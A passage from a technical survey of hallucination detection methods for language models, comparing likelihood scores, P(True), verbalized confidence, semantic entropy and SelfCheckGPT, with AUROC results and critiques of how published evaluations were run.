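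In maths, Vashurin and colleagues found that longer solutions were more often wrong, probably because harder problems need more steps, and their method keeps that part of the trend. *TokUR* (2025) found that dividing log-likelihood by length lowered its AUROC on three maths datasets, and that length alone was a competitive detector. Kadavath and colleagues had averaged the loss because harder coding problems need longer programs, and they did not want their score to measure length. Both choices are defensible, but a test that includes only the length-normalised score may leave out the stronger baseline.

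### Temperature

Many-sample scores also depend on the sampling temperature. If it is too low, the samples are too alike to reveal the model's uncertainty, and if it is too high, they contain mistakes the model would rarely make in normal use.

Of the temperatures Kuhn and colleagues tried, 0.5 gave the highest AUROC for both length-normalised entropy and semantic entropy, on TriviaQA and CoQA. Kadavath and colleagues had used 1.0, which by this evidence would have weakened their entropy baseline considerably. A new method can therefore outperform an entropy baseline partly because the baseline was run at a poor temperature.

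Temperature can change which detector performs better. On CoQA, length-normalised entropy scored higher than semantic entropy at high temperatures. Kuhn and colleagues inspected samples drawn at a temperature of 1.5 and found that many were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage. The program that groups answers by meaning was right about only 61% of the pairs they checked, compared with more than 92% at lower temperatures.

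The sampling method also affects AUROC. A form of beam search, which concentrates on the most probable continuations, produced less varied samples and lowered the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.758 to 0.735.

### Is one answer enough?

A score computed from the greedy answer has no sampling temperature to get wrong, and it costs almost nothing because the application needs that answer anyway. Aichberger and colleagues argue that it's also as well founded in theory as entropy. They start from scoring rules, which penalise a forecast according to what actually happens. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty for each sampled answer is −log P(answer), and the average penalty is the answer entropy. The zero-one rule instead charges 1 whenever a sampled answer differs from the model's most likely one, and nothing otherwise. The average penalty is then

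1 − P(most likely answer)

For *Middlemarch* this is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. Using −log P(most likely answer) instead ranks questions in the same order. Greedy decoding doesn't always find the most likely answer, but it usually comes close. Aichberger and colleagues call the score computed from the greedy answer G-NLL (greedy negative log-likelihood). In the example, this is the unnormalised sequence score, 0.92.

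The theory also suggests why one answer might work better than ten. A good entropy estimate depends on rare answers, which a small sample will often miss, while G-NLL requires only a likely one. Aichberger and colleagues checked this in a simulation with a vocabulary of 20 tokens and answers four tokens long, which was small enough for them to calculate the true values. Greedy decoding usually gave an accurate estimate of the highest probability, but entropy estimates varied substantially even with several samples.

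They then tested G-NLL on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SVAMP, a set of elementary maths problems. The models were two sizes of Llama 3.1 and a 7-billion-parameter Falcon Mamba, each with and without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests, as chat assistants get). The other scores used ten samples per question:

| Score | Answers used | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| G-NLL | 1 | 0.721 |
| Semantic entropy, best of three versions | 10 | 0.707 |
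| Length-normalised entropy | 10 | 0.689 |
| Answer entropy | 10 | 0.677 |

Aichberger and colleagues used separate questions to pick the best of three temperatures for the sampling methods, so an obviously bad setting does not explain the result. G-NLL had the highest AUROC in 13 of the 18 settings. It was beaten in all three settings on the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama, the closest of the six models to a modern assistant, by about 0.01 for short answers and 0.04 for full sentences. For full sentences, no method had an average AUROC above 0.65 on any model.

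*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same research group in Linz, is less favourable to G-NLL. It averages results over several LLM judges so that they depend less on any one labeller. G-NLL was among the top three methods in 38% of the tests, compared with 56% for length-normalised semantic entropy. Answer entropy never reached the top three, with or without length normalisation, which makes it a weak baseline for judging a new detector.

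In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) use only the first content-bearing token of the greedy answer. They reason that this token often commits the model to a particular person or place. To get a confidence score, they compute the entropy of the 100 most likely tokens at that position, divide it by its maximum (log 100) and subtract the result from 1. For *Middlemarch*, this gives 1 − 1.04/4.61 = 0.77. One weakness in this example is that the score treats "George" and "Eliot" as rival answers and ignores the choice between Eliot and Orwell after "George".

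On TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of short factual questions, first-token confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.820 across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The share of ten sampled answers that agreed in meaning with the greedy answer had a mean AUROC of 0.793 and required about eleven times as much generation. First-token confidence was significantly better in three of the six combinations of model and dataset, and the other three differences could be due to chance. Gabriel and Wang drew all their samples at temperature 0.7 without tuning it, so the sampling method might have done better at another temperature. They also did not test sequence probability or P(True), so their result doesn't show whether the first token is better than the whole answer.

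Villani and colleagues' results also support using scores that need little computation. Perplexity had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy on all eight datasets with GPT-4o mini and on five of eight with Llama 3 8B. They propose a score that combines the mean and maximum token entropy of one answer, after converting each to its rank among token entropies from other answers. Across 80 combinations of model and dataset, this score was statistically indistinguishable from several methods that use many samples. But in the detailed results for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, methods outside the single-answer group came first in 14 of 16 cases, so extra computation can still improve detection.

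For short factual answers, a single answer's probabilities are often about as informative as ten samples, and sometimes more so. Aichberger and colleagues point out that neither Kuhn and colleagues nor the Oxford group's 2024 paper on semantic entropy included single-answer likelihood as a baseline. Those papers show that grouping by meaning improves on entropy over strings, but they did not test whether ten samples were needed.

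Using both kinds of evidence may be better. *From Tokens to Semantics* finds that token probabilities and disagreement in meaning fail on different questions, and builds its detectors from the token features and meanings of all the sampled answers. The benefit may be small, though. Adding agreement between samples to first-token confidence raised Gabriel and Wang's mean AUROC by only 0.021. Neither kind of evidence helps much when a model is confidently wrong. For example, if the *Middlemarch* model had given "Jane Austen" a probability of 0.99, every score in this family would have rated the answer as unlikely to be a hallucination.

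## P(True): asking the model whether its answer is right

P(True) is a score obtained by prompting a model a second time to judge an answer it has already written. Entropy and likelihood scores instead use the probabilities the model computes while writing the answer. Kadavath and colleagues proposed P(True) in 2022, and many papers now use it as a baseline. Its AUROC ranges from below 0.5 in some recent tests to above 0.95 in others. Much of this variation is due to differences between models and tasks, but researchers also use the name for several different procedures.

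### The basic procedure

Take the question about who wrote *Middlemarch* again. The basic version of P(True) has four steps:

1. The model answers the question as usual, say with "George Eliot".
2. A second prompt repeats the question, gives "George Eliot" as a proposed answer, and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False.
3. The software reads off the probability that the model would reply "(A)". This is P(True).
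4. To get an error score, researchers subtract P(True) from 1.

Likelihood scores can be low because the probability is split among different wordings of the same answer. In the earlier example, "George Eliot" had a probability of only 0.40, partly because the model might have written "Eliot" instead. The second prompt avoids this problem by having the model choose between two lettered options, which have no alternative wordings.

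Kadavath and colleagues developed this format in stages. They first found that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions, as long as the options were lettered and all appeared in the prompt. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration worse, because even the largest model was biased against choosing it. Showing one option at a time and asking whether it was true worked better. When the options came from existing tests, the largest model's probabilities were accurate except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

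Models had more trouble judging their own answers than judging the options in a test. A wrong answer that a model wrote is usually one it rates as plausible, whereas a wrong test option may be obviously wrong. Kadavath and colleagues also had models judge each other's answers, and found that answers from smaller models were easier to classify, whichever model did the judging. The AUROC of P(True) therefore depends on both the model that wrote the answers and the model that judges them.

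### Showing the model its other answers

In a stronger version, the model sees several of its own sampled answers before it judges one of them. Kadavath and colleagues drew five answers at temperature 1 and listed them in the prompt as brainstormed ideas. One of their prompts asks who the third president of the United States was. It lists James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington, then asks whether "James Monroe" is true or false. (The third president was Jefferson.)

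The list shows the model other possible answers and how often each one came up. This version of P(True) can therefore use agreement between samples, the evidence semantic entropy relies on. It also takes more compute than the basic version, since the model has to generate the extra answers.

Either version can begin with worked examples, each containing a question, a proposed answer and the correct verdict. Kadavath and colleagues tried a fixed prompt with six examples that they wrote themselves and did not optimise, and a "20-shot" prompt with 20 examples taken at random from the test itself. The 20-shot prompt needs answers already marked right or wrong, whereas entropy scores need no labels. "Zero-shot" normally means that a prompt has no worked examples, but Kadavath and colleagues also use it for tests with the fixed prompt.

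### What the original study found

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on the same four Anthropic models as their entropy scores, the largest with 52 billion parameters. The models had been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Three of the five tasks had short answers: TriviaQA, arithmetic, and LAMBADA, in which the model supplies the missing last word of a passage. The other two, the Python problems in HumanEval and the school maths problems in GSM8K, required a full written solution.

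Self-evaluation improved with model size in almost every case. Answers to which the largest model assigned a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers in general. This advantage grew with model size.

Showing the model other samples helped considerably on the three short-answer tasks, but less on HumanEval and GSM8K, possibly because two sampled programs or worked solutions are rarely identical, so a list of them doesn't make the most common result obvious.

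Extra worked examples improved calibration more than AUROC. With only the fixed prompt, the 52-billion-parameter model gave noticeably higher scores to right answers than to wrong ones, but the scores were poor estimates of the chance of being right. For instance, almost every arithmetic answer had a P(True) above 0.5. On HumanEval and GSM8K, the fixed prompt appeared to pick out right answers better than the 20-shot prompt.

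A detector comparison that uses only AUROC will therefore miss most of the benefit of worked examples, as well as some practical problems such as miscalibration. In a short experiment, Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless had badly calibrated probabilities, and that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this. When there are only two options, changing the temperature moves every probability towards or away from one half but keeps the answers in the same order. Miscalibration of this kind would make P(True) misleading as a probability without affecting its AUROC.

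### P(IK) is a trained predictor

The same paper introduced P(IK), the probability that "I know". P(True) rates a particular answer, while P(IK) estimates from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. P(IK) also requires training. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each training question and marked them right or wrong. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and ten times with "I don't know". They added an output to the language model and trained the whole model to predict these labels.

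For testing, they counted a question as known if the model got it right in more than half of its sampled answers. The largest model had these AUROCs:

| Test | Trained on TriviaQA only | Trained on every task except GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia carried over well to arithmetic but poorly to LAMBADA and GSM8K. The trivia-trained predictor gave low scores to nearly all LAMBADA questions.

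P(IK) gives one score per question, so a high AUROC could mean that it has learned which questions are hard for any model. Kadavath and colleagues checked this with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. On trivia questions that only the first model got right, the first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 and the second's was 0.409. On questions that only the second model got right, the first model's average was 0.408 and the second's was 0.477. Each predictor had therefore learned something about its own model, but the differences were small.

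The 0.864 comes from a predictor trained on many labelled answers to questions of the same kind, and it measures how well that predictor separates questions rather than answers. Quoting it as a result for P(True) would therefore be a mistake.

### Confidence stated in words

A simpler, black-box method is to ask the model to write down how confident it is, usually as a percentage next to its answer. This is called verbalized confidence.

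The main weakness of asking a model to rate its confidence is that many models give nearly the same number every time. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that only 3 to 13% of the small models' ratings were below the maximum, and AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683. Ties explain these low scores. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are wrong, and a model gives the maximum rating to all but three. Even if those three are all wrong, the other 27 wrong answers tie with every right one, and the AUROC is only 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

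The models in that study were less confident on average on harder questions, so they had some information about difficulty, but very little of it showed in their individual ratings.

### One name, several detectors

Kuhn and colleagues tested P(True) on OPT, a family of open models from Meta, using versions with up to 30 billion parameters. They included sampled answers in the prompt, but limited computing power restricted them to ten worked examples. P(True) did so much worse than semantic entropy that they left it out of their opening chart to avoid stretching the scale. The choice of model is a more likely explanation than the small number of examples, since Kadavath and colleagues had found that extra examples did little for AUROC and that larger models were better at judging answers.

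Li and colleagues list the method as "self-evaluation" in OpenHalDet. They prompt the model to act as a strict teacher and grade the proposed answer as correct or incorrect. The prompt includes no samples or worked examples. The score is the probability of the verdict if token probabilities are available, and 0 or 1 otherwise. When the score can only be 0 or 1, AUROC is the average of the share of wrong answers the model rejects and the share of right answers it accepts. For example, a model that rejects 60% of wrong answers and accepts 90% of right ones has an AUROC of 0.75.

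Three papers from 2026 use further variants: *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod), *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (Voss) and *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues).

| Study | Models | Own samples shown | Worked examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | Anthropic models, up to 52B | none or five | six or 20 | probability of "(A)" |
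| Kuhn and colleagues | OPT, up to 30B | yes | ten | probability of "True" |
| Li and colleagues | Llama and Qwen | none | none | probability of the verdict, or 0 or 1 |
| Phalod | open models, 1.1B to 8B | none | none | "True" relative to "False" |
| Voss | GPT-4o, Gemini and others | none | none | self-assessed probability |
| Meyer and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek Flash | none | none | a number the model writes |

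(B stands for billion parameters.)

The way researchers calculate the probability can also affect the ranking. Phalod divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False", which leaves out any other reply. Suppose the model assigns 0.60 to "True" and 0.20 to "False" for one answer, and 0.50 and 0.05 for another. The first answer has the higher raw probability of "True", but after the division it scores 0.75 and the second scores 0.91.

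Papers also use different names for nearly the same method. Meyer and colleagues have the model write a probability in a second call, after it has answered, and name this P(True). Li and colleagues use almost the same procedure but name it verbalized confidence.

A paper that reports beating P(True) has therefore beaten one of these variants on particular models. Most recent variants leave out the sampled answers, which in the original study improved results on short factual questions, the kind most detector tests use. Poor implementation only partly explains P(True)'s reputation. The Oxford group's 2024 study used the fuller version, with samples and worked examples, and P(True) still had a lower average AUROC than semantic entropy. In OpenHalDet, the bare version's average AUROC on question answering ranged from 0.68 to 0.77, depending on the model.

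### A test on questions about tables

Voss provides some of the strongest evidence against P(True). The study used 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables from the WikiTableQuestions benchmark and 836 harder ones from TableBench. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, though not every model with every method.

Two of the five methods asked the model to evaluate its own answer. For stated confidence, the model gave a number from 0 to 100 with its answer. For P(True), it answered first and was then asked in a separate turn whether the answer was correct. The other three methods measured whether the answer changed. Semantic entropy and the share of samples that agreed with the most common answer both used the same five sampled answers. Voss's own method presented the same table in four file formats and measured how often the answers agreed.

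On WikiTableQuestions, the AUROCs were:

| Model | P(True) | Stated confidence | Agreement across formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.507 | 0.812 | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.608 | 0.664 | 0.735 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.568 | 0.523 | 0.737 |

On TableBench, P(True) had an AUROC ranging from 0.423 for Gemini to 0.768 for GPT-4o, while the three agreement methods ranged from 0.776 to 0.858. Gemini's AUROC was reliably below 0.5, so its wrong answers tended to get a higher P(True) than its right ones.

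Voss concludes that P(True) and stated confidence do not work for questions about tables, and cites similar findings for mathematics and database queries. In these tests, this version of P(True) was a poor detector, with a lower AUROC than the agreement methods on every model for which Voss ran both. This is possibly because many of the errors were in counting or adding up entries, and the model may not redo the sum when it gives a quick verdict.

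The wider claim about self-evaluation is harder to accept, because Gemini's stated confidence is also self-evaluation, and its AUROC of 0.812 on WikiTableQuestions was higher than that of agreement across formats for the same model. Gemini's ratings averaged 89% and varied more than the other models' ratings. GPT-4o answered most accurately when the models were asked to state their confidence, but its ratings averaged 99.5% and had an AUROC of only 0.522.

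P(True)'s best result was an AUROC of 0.768, with GPT-4o on TableBench, but Voss did not run the agreement methods on that model and benchmark, so their scores cannot be compared there. The study also did not test the version of P(True) that shows the model its own samples. Combining P(True) with agreement across formats raised AUROC by 0.007 to 0.013 over agreement alone. The gain was small but occurred on all three models tested, and Voss accepts that self-evaluation can be useful in combination with other methods.

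Voss scored each method on the answers from its own run, and the answers differed between runs. Gemini got 65.5% of the questions right when it stated its confidence in the same reply, and 74.5% in the P(True) run. The AUROCs of 0.507 and 0.812 therefore describe partly different sets of answers. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap of 0.3, but it means the gap does not measure only the effect of asking in a second turn.

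### Newer models and reasoning models

Meyer and colleagues got very different results from newer models in September 2026. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash 100 TriviaQA questions and dropped one whose answer is disputed:

| Score | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek Flash |
|---|---|---|
| P(True), written as a number | 0.959 | 0.920 |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.937 | 0.956 |
| Agreement with three more samples | 0.790 | 0.765 |

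Here both kinds of self-evaluation did much better than agreement, the reverse of Voss's finding. However, the agreement score was a weak baseline because with three extra samples it can take only four values, which produces many ties.

The test was also very small, with eight mistakes by Sonnet and nine by DeepSeek. Sonnet's eight wrong answers and 91 right ones form 728 pairs. Each wrong answer is in 91 of them, so a single mistake can change the AUROC by as much as 0.125. The difference between 0.959 and 0.937 is far too small to show which kind of self-evaluation is better.

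Meyer and colleagues then tested two new prompts on the same answers. The first asked for the probability that the answer was correct, and the second for the probability that it was incorrect. Sonnet's AUROC fell from 0.959 to 0.927 with the first and 0.909 with the second, while DeepSeek's rose from 0.920 to 0.944 with the first. Between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8 only because the wording had changed. Developers who want to block answers below a fixed P(True) would therefore need to test the exact prompt they plan to use.

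Phalod also found that prompt wording matters, using small models and multiple-choice questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, P(True) with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.548 with one prompt and 0.620 with another. The baseline, a length-normalised likelihood, scored 0.611, so P(True) beat it only with the second prompt.

The model and the subject mattered even more. P(True) raised the AUROC for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from the baseline's 0.555 to 0.886 on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, but only from 0.593 to 0.667 on TruthfulQA. Likelihood without length normalisation often did better than P(True) on TruthfulQA, so part of P(True)'s advantage came from comparing it with the weaker of two baselines that need little compute.

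One of the models Phalod tested was trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Its P(True) did worse than the baseline on both sets of questions. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC was 0.494, compared with 0.614 for the baseline. This is only weak evidence that reasoning models judge their own answers poorly, because Phalod took the probability of "True" as the next token, which gave the model no chance to reason first. The model also differed from the others in more than its reasoning training.

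*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared groups of instruction-tuned and reasoning models on three sets of short-answer questions, using several confidence methods including P(True). The groups differed only slightly, which the paper attributes to the questions needing little reasoning. Mathematics is a better test of what reasoning adds. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that on maths problems, combining stated confidence with agreement between samples gave reasoning models a higher average AUROC than either did alone.

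## Semantic entropy and other comparisons of sampled answers

Semantic entropy compares sampled answers by a fixed procedure, whereas P(True) can use them only by showing them to the model and asking it to judge whether a proposed answer is true. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and the same Oxford group published a revised version in *Nature* in 2024.

### The algorithm

The method has five steps:

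1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten.
2. Calculate each answer's probability from its tokens.
3. Put answers that mean the same thing into one group.
4. Add up the probabilities within each group.
5. Take the entropy of the group totals.

In symbols, with one group for each meaning:

P(meaning) = Σ P(answer), over the answers in the group

semantic entropy = −Σ P(meaning) × log P(meaning)

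Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy of the three strings is 0.94. Grouping the first two, which mean the same thing, gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33. In the earlier version of this example, the second answer was "Rome", so no two answers shared a meaning and grouping would leave the entropy at 0.94.

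Step 3 needs a rule for when two answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues require each answer to entail the other, so that a reader could infer either from the other. Entailment in one direction is not enough, because a detailed answer can entail a vague one without the reverse being true.

The software puts the question in front of both answers before comparing them, because "Paris" on its own is not a statement and entails nothing, but as a reply to the question it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris". It then passes both texts to DeBERTa, a small language model trained to classify pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neither, and repeats the test with the answers in the opposite order.

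The first sampled answer starts a group. The software compares each later answer with the first member of every existing group, adds it to a group if the two entail each other, and otherwise starts a new one. This saves comparisons, but it assumes that if A means the same as B and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. DeBERTa sometimes treats near matches as equivalent, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that the groups usually looked clear-cut.

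### Counting answers instead of adding probabilities

When token probabilities are unavailable, as they were for GPT-4, each group's share of the sampled answers can replace its probability. Papers call this version discrete semantic entropy. Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1:

−(0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.2 × log 0.2 + 0.1 × log 0.1) = 0.80

The score would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

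The version that uses probabilities can give a different result for the same groups. Say the answers in the three groups have total probabilities of 0.42, 0.06 and 0.02. They add up to only 0.50 because the model could have written many other things. Dividing each by 0.50 gives 0.84, 0.12 and 0.04, which have an entropy of 0.53.

Semantic entropy seems to lose little in practice when it is computed from text alone, without the model's probabilities. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, compared the versions with and without probabilities on three open models and four question sets. With five samples and length-normalised probabilities, the two versions' AUROCs differed by at most 0.012 across the 12 combinations, and both averaged 0.765. Without length normalisation, the version with probabilities averaged 0.745.

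### The change of formula

The 2023 paper defined semantic entropy as above but estimated it with a different formula:

−(1 / number of groups) × Σ log P(meaning)

For groups with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, this gives (0.36 + 1.61 + 2.30) / 3 = 1.42. The 2024 version weights each logarithm by its group's probability, which gives 0.80.

In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues write that the new estimator gave much better results, though the two estimators should have the same expected value. But the formula in the 2023 paper averages over groups, so a meaning that came up once counts as much as one that came up seven times. The expected values would match if the formula averaged over the ten sampled answers instead. Seven answers would then contribute 0.36 each, two 1.61 each and one 2.30, for an average of 0.80.

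The old formula can therefore rank questions in the wrong order. If nine answers agree and one differs, it gives 1.20. If the answers split five to five, it gives 0.69, which wrongly implies that the model is more certain. The 2024 formula gives 0.33 and 0.69 for the same two cases.

Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, inspected the 2023 code and found that it did count each group once. They recalculated the score with weights, using the same OPT models as the 2023 study. AUROC rose in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The results for the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, were:

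| Dataset | 2023 formula | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.438 | 0.864 |
| CoQA | 0.745 | 0.767 |
| TriviaQA | 0.817 | 0.831 |

The correction matters most on TruthfulQA, where answers are whole sentences. With the 2023 formula, three of the four models had AUROCs below 0.5 there. A paper that reports beating semantic entropy on long answers may have beaten only that formula.

Aichberger and colleagues found that results improved when they used the raw group totals inside the logarithm and divided by their sum only outside it. The formula in the Oxford blog post has the same form. With totals of 0.42, 0.06 and 0.02, this gives 1.22 instead of 0.53. The extra 0.69 is −log 0.50, and it grows as the sampled answers cover less of the model's probability. This version combines disagreement in meaning with plain likelihood, so a high AUROC could be due to either.

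### The 2023 results

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters on about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. With ten samples per question, the largest model had these AUROCs:

| Score | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Counting meanings is a cruder score because it treats ten answers split 8, 1 and 1 among three meanings the same as ten split 4, 3 and 3. It works especially badly on CoQA, probably because of ties. Ten answers had 1.27 different meanings on average when the model was right and 1.77 when it was wrong. These averages imply that all ten samples had one meaning for at least 73% of the right answers and 23% of the wrong ones, so at least one in six pairs of a right and a wrong answer is tied.

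The 2023 version of semantic entropy could break some of those ties because its code did not rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. A single group with a total probability of 0.9 got a lower score than a single group with a total of 0.3. Some of the improvement over counting may therefore have come from the likelihood of the answers rather than their meaning.

The improvement over length-normalised entropy, which scored 0.80 and 0.75, was much smaller. It grew with the number of samples and the size of the model. Kuhn and colleagues also tried up to 20 samples with three smaller models on CoQA and found no significant benefit beyond ten.

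Farquhar and colleagues later disclosed that bugs related to tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, had made the 2023 results "much worse than they would have been otherwise". Because of these bugs and the change of formula, 0.83 and 0.77 are poor estimates of what the current method would score on those models. The bugs may also have lowered the scores of the entropy baselines, which rely on the same token probabilities, so the size of the original advantage is uncertain too.

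### The 2024 results

The 2024 study used newer models, more datasets and longer answers. Even short facts had to come as full sentences, which the models in the 2023 study had struggled to write. For these longer answers, the researchers used general-purpose language models to judge entailment. According to *Hallucination Detector*, a summary of the study from the education company DeepLearning.AI, GPT-3.5 made the judgements, and the average AUROCs over five datasets and six models were:

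| Score | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy baseline | 0.691 |

Out of 100 randomly chosen pairs of a wrong and a right answer, semantic entropy puts about 79 in the right order and the entropy baseline about 69. Semantic entropy therefore misorders about a third fewer pairs, 21 instead of 31. The difference in how many wrong answers the two methods catch depends on the threshold, and isn't necessarily ten in every 100.

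Semantic entropy's advantage over entropy is about three times as large as it was on TriviaQA in 2023. Longer answers are a plausible reason, because a full sentence can be worded in many more ways than a name, and only semantic entropy ignores the wording. The better formula and the corrected code may also have helped. The sampling temperature of 1 may have contributed too, since Kuhn and colleagues had found that 0.5 was better for both scores on their models. The averages don't show how much each factor contributed.

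### When grouping goes wrong

Kuhn and colleagues checked the grouping by hand on 300 pairs of answers from each dataset. DeBERTa classified 92.7% of the TriviaQA pairs and about 95% of the CoQA pairs correctly. Even small error rates can add up, because ten answers with the same meaning need nine successful comparisons to end up in one group. If 7% of comparisons failed independently, all nine would succeed only about half the time. The real success rate is probably higher, because many sampled answers are identical and errors are likely to be concentrated on a few difficult questions.

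Farquhar and colleagues describe a different kind of failure. For one question, some sampled answers gave a full date and others only a year. The program grouped them separately, so the model appeared uncertain. The entailment rule was working as designed, because a full date entails its year but the year does not entail the full date. The rule cannot distinguish a less specific answer from one that disagrees. With five answers of each kind, the score would have been 0.69, the same as if the model had named two different people equally often.

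Grouping can also merge answers that differ in meaning. For a question about what encephalitis inflames, the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer, though they are different answers to that question. Mistakes like this lower the entropy, so a confabulation may go unnoticed. Farquhar and colleagues recommend checking real examples before relying on the method, although they found that judging whether two answers match is generally much easier for a model than answering the question.

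Other researchers have changed the grouping step while keeping the method's name. Li and colleagues kept two-way entailment in OpenHalDet but used a different entailment model from some earlier implementations. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) replaces entailment with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each answer's meaning. It groups answers whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.75 (identical directions score 1). This works across languages, but answers can be similar without agreeing. "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" differ by one letter and could easily be grouped together, even though sotorasib targets only G12C.

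Ciosek and colleagues found two bugs in the code from the 2024 study. The code put identical answers into different groups when DeBERTa did not classify a text as entailing itself, which they describe as rare. It also left out the probabilities of the tokens that end an answer, so the probabilities of different answers sometimes added up to more than 1. They do not report how much either bug changed the published AUROCs.

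### SelfCheckGPT

Semantic entropy gives each question a single score, so it stays low when nine of ten samples are "Paris", even if the user received "London". *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) instead compares the samples with the specific text being checked. It scores a passage sentence by sentence and needs no token probabilities.

The model writes a passage at temperature 0 and then 20 more at temperature 1 from the same prompt. In the most accurate of the five versions of the method, a language model answers whether each sample supports each sentence of the original passage. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. A sentence that 15 of the 20 samples support scores 0.25 if the other five replies are "no". Another version uses an entailment classifier's probability that the sample contradicts the sentence. The simplest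 version counts words in the samples and flags a sentence if it contains a word that rarely appears in them.

For their test, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about people, and annotators marked all 1,908 sentences. They found 40% to be entirely wrong and another 33% partly wrong. The researchers reported the area under the precision–recall curve instead of AUROC. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong sentences that get flagged. Random scores give an area equal to the base rate, which here is 73%:

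| Score | Area under the precision–recall curve (%) |
|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, language model as checker | 93.4 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment classifier | 92.5 |
| Least likely token in the sentence | 87.5 |
| SelfCheckGPT, word counts | 85.6 |
| Average token loss | 83.2 |
| Random | 73.0 |

The 93.4 is therefore not comparable with an AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy. The best version of SelfCheckGPT scored ten points higher than average token loss, but only six points higher than a score based on the least likely token. The least-likely-token score needs no extra samples, and it did better than the three weaker versions of SelfCheckGPT.

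Some of the articles were entirely invented, so a method could also score well just by flagging those articles. A harder test excluded them and counted only entirely wrong sentences as errors. The best version of SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2 on this test, compared with 38.9 for average token loss and 29.7 for random scores. It can therefore find invented sentences in partly true articles, though much less reliably than one would expect from the 93.4.

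The best version used ChatGPT to check articles written by GPT-3. When GPT-3 checked its own text with four samples, its scores had a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings of whole articles, compared with 0.76 for ChatGPT's. The method therefore does not depend much on a second model, but in early trials weaker models could not do the checking at all.

Semantic entropy can also be used on longer text, though less directly. Farquhar and colleagues extract individual claims from a paragraph, generate questions that each claim might answer, and have the model answer those questions again. They calculate semantic entropy from the new answers. SelfCheckGPT instead judges whole sentences, although Manakul and colleagues acknowledge that one sentence can contain both true and false statements.

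### Answers that are partly alike

Semantic entropy treats any two answers as either the same or different in meaning. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) describes alternatives, including one that scores how similar each pair of answers is and uses the scores as link weights in a network. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea to generalise semantic entropy.

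The method builds a square table of similarities between every pair of answers, or every pair of groups, and scales it so that the diagonal adds up to 1. The table's eigenvalues, λ, describe how much independent variation the answers contain. The score is the entropy of these eigenvalues, −Σ λ log λ, known as the von Neumann entropy.

For two equally common answers with a similarity of s, the table and its eigenvalues are:

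| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 × s |
| Answer 2 | 0.5 × s | 0.5 |

λ = (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2

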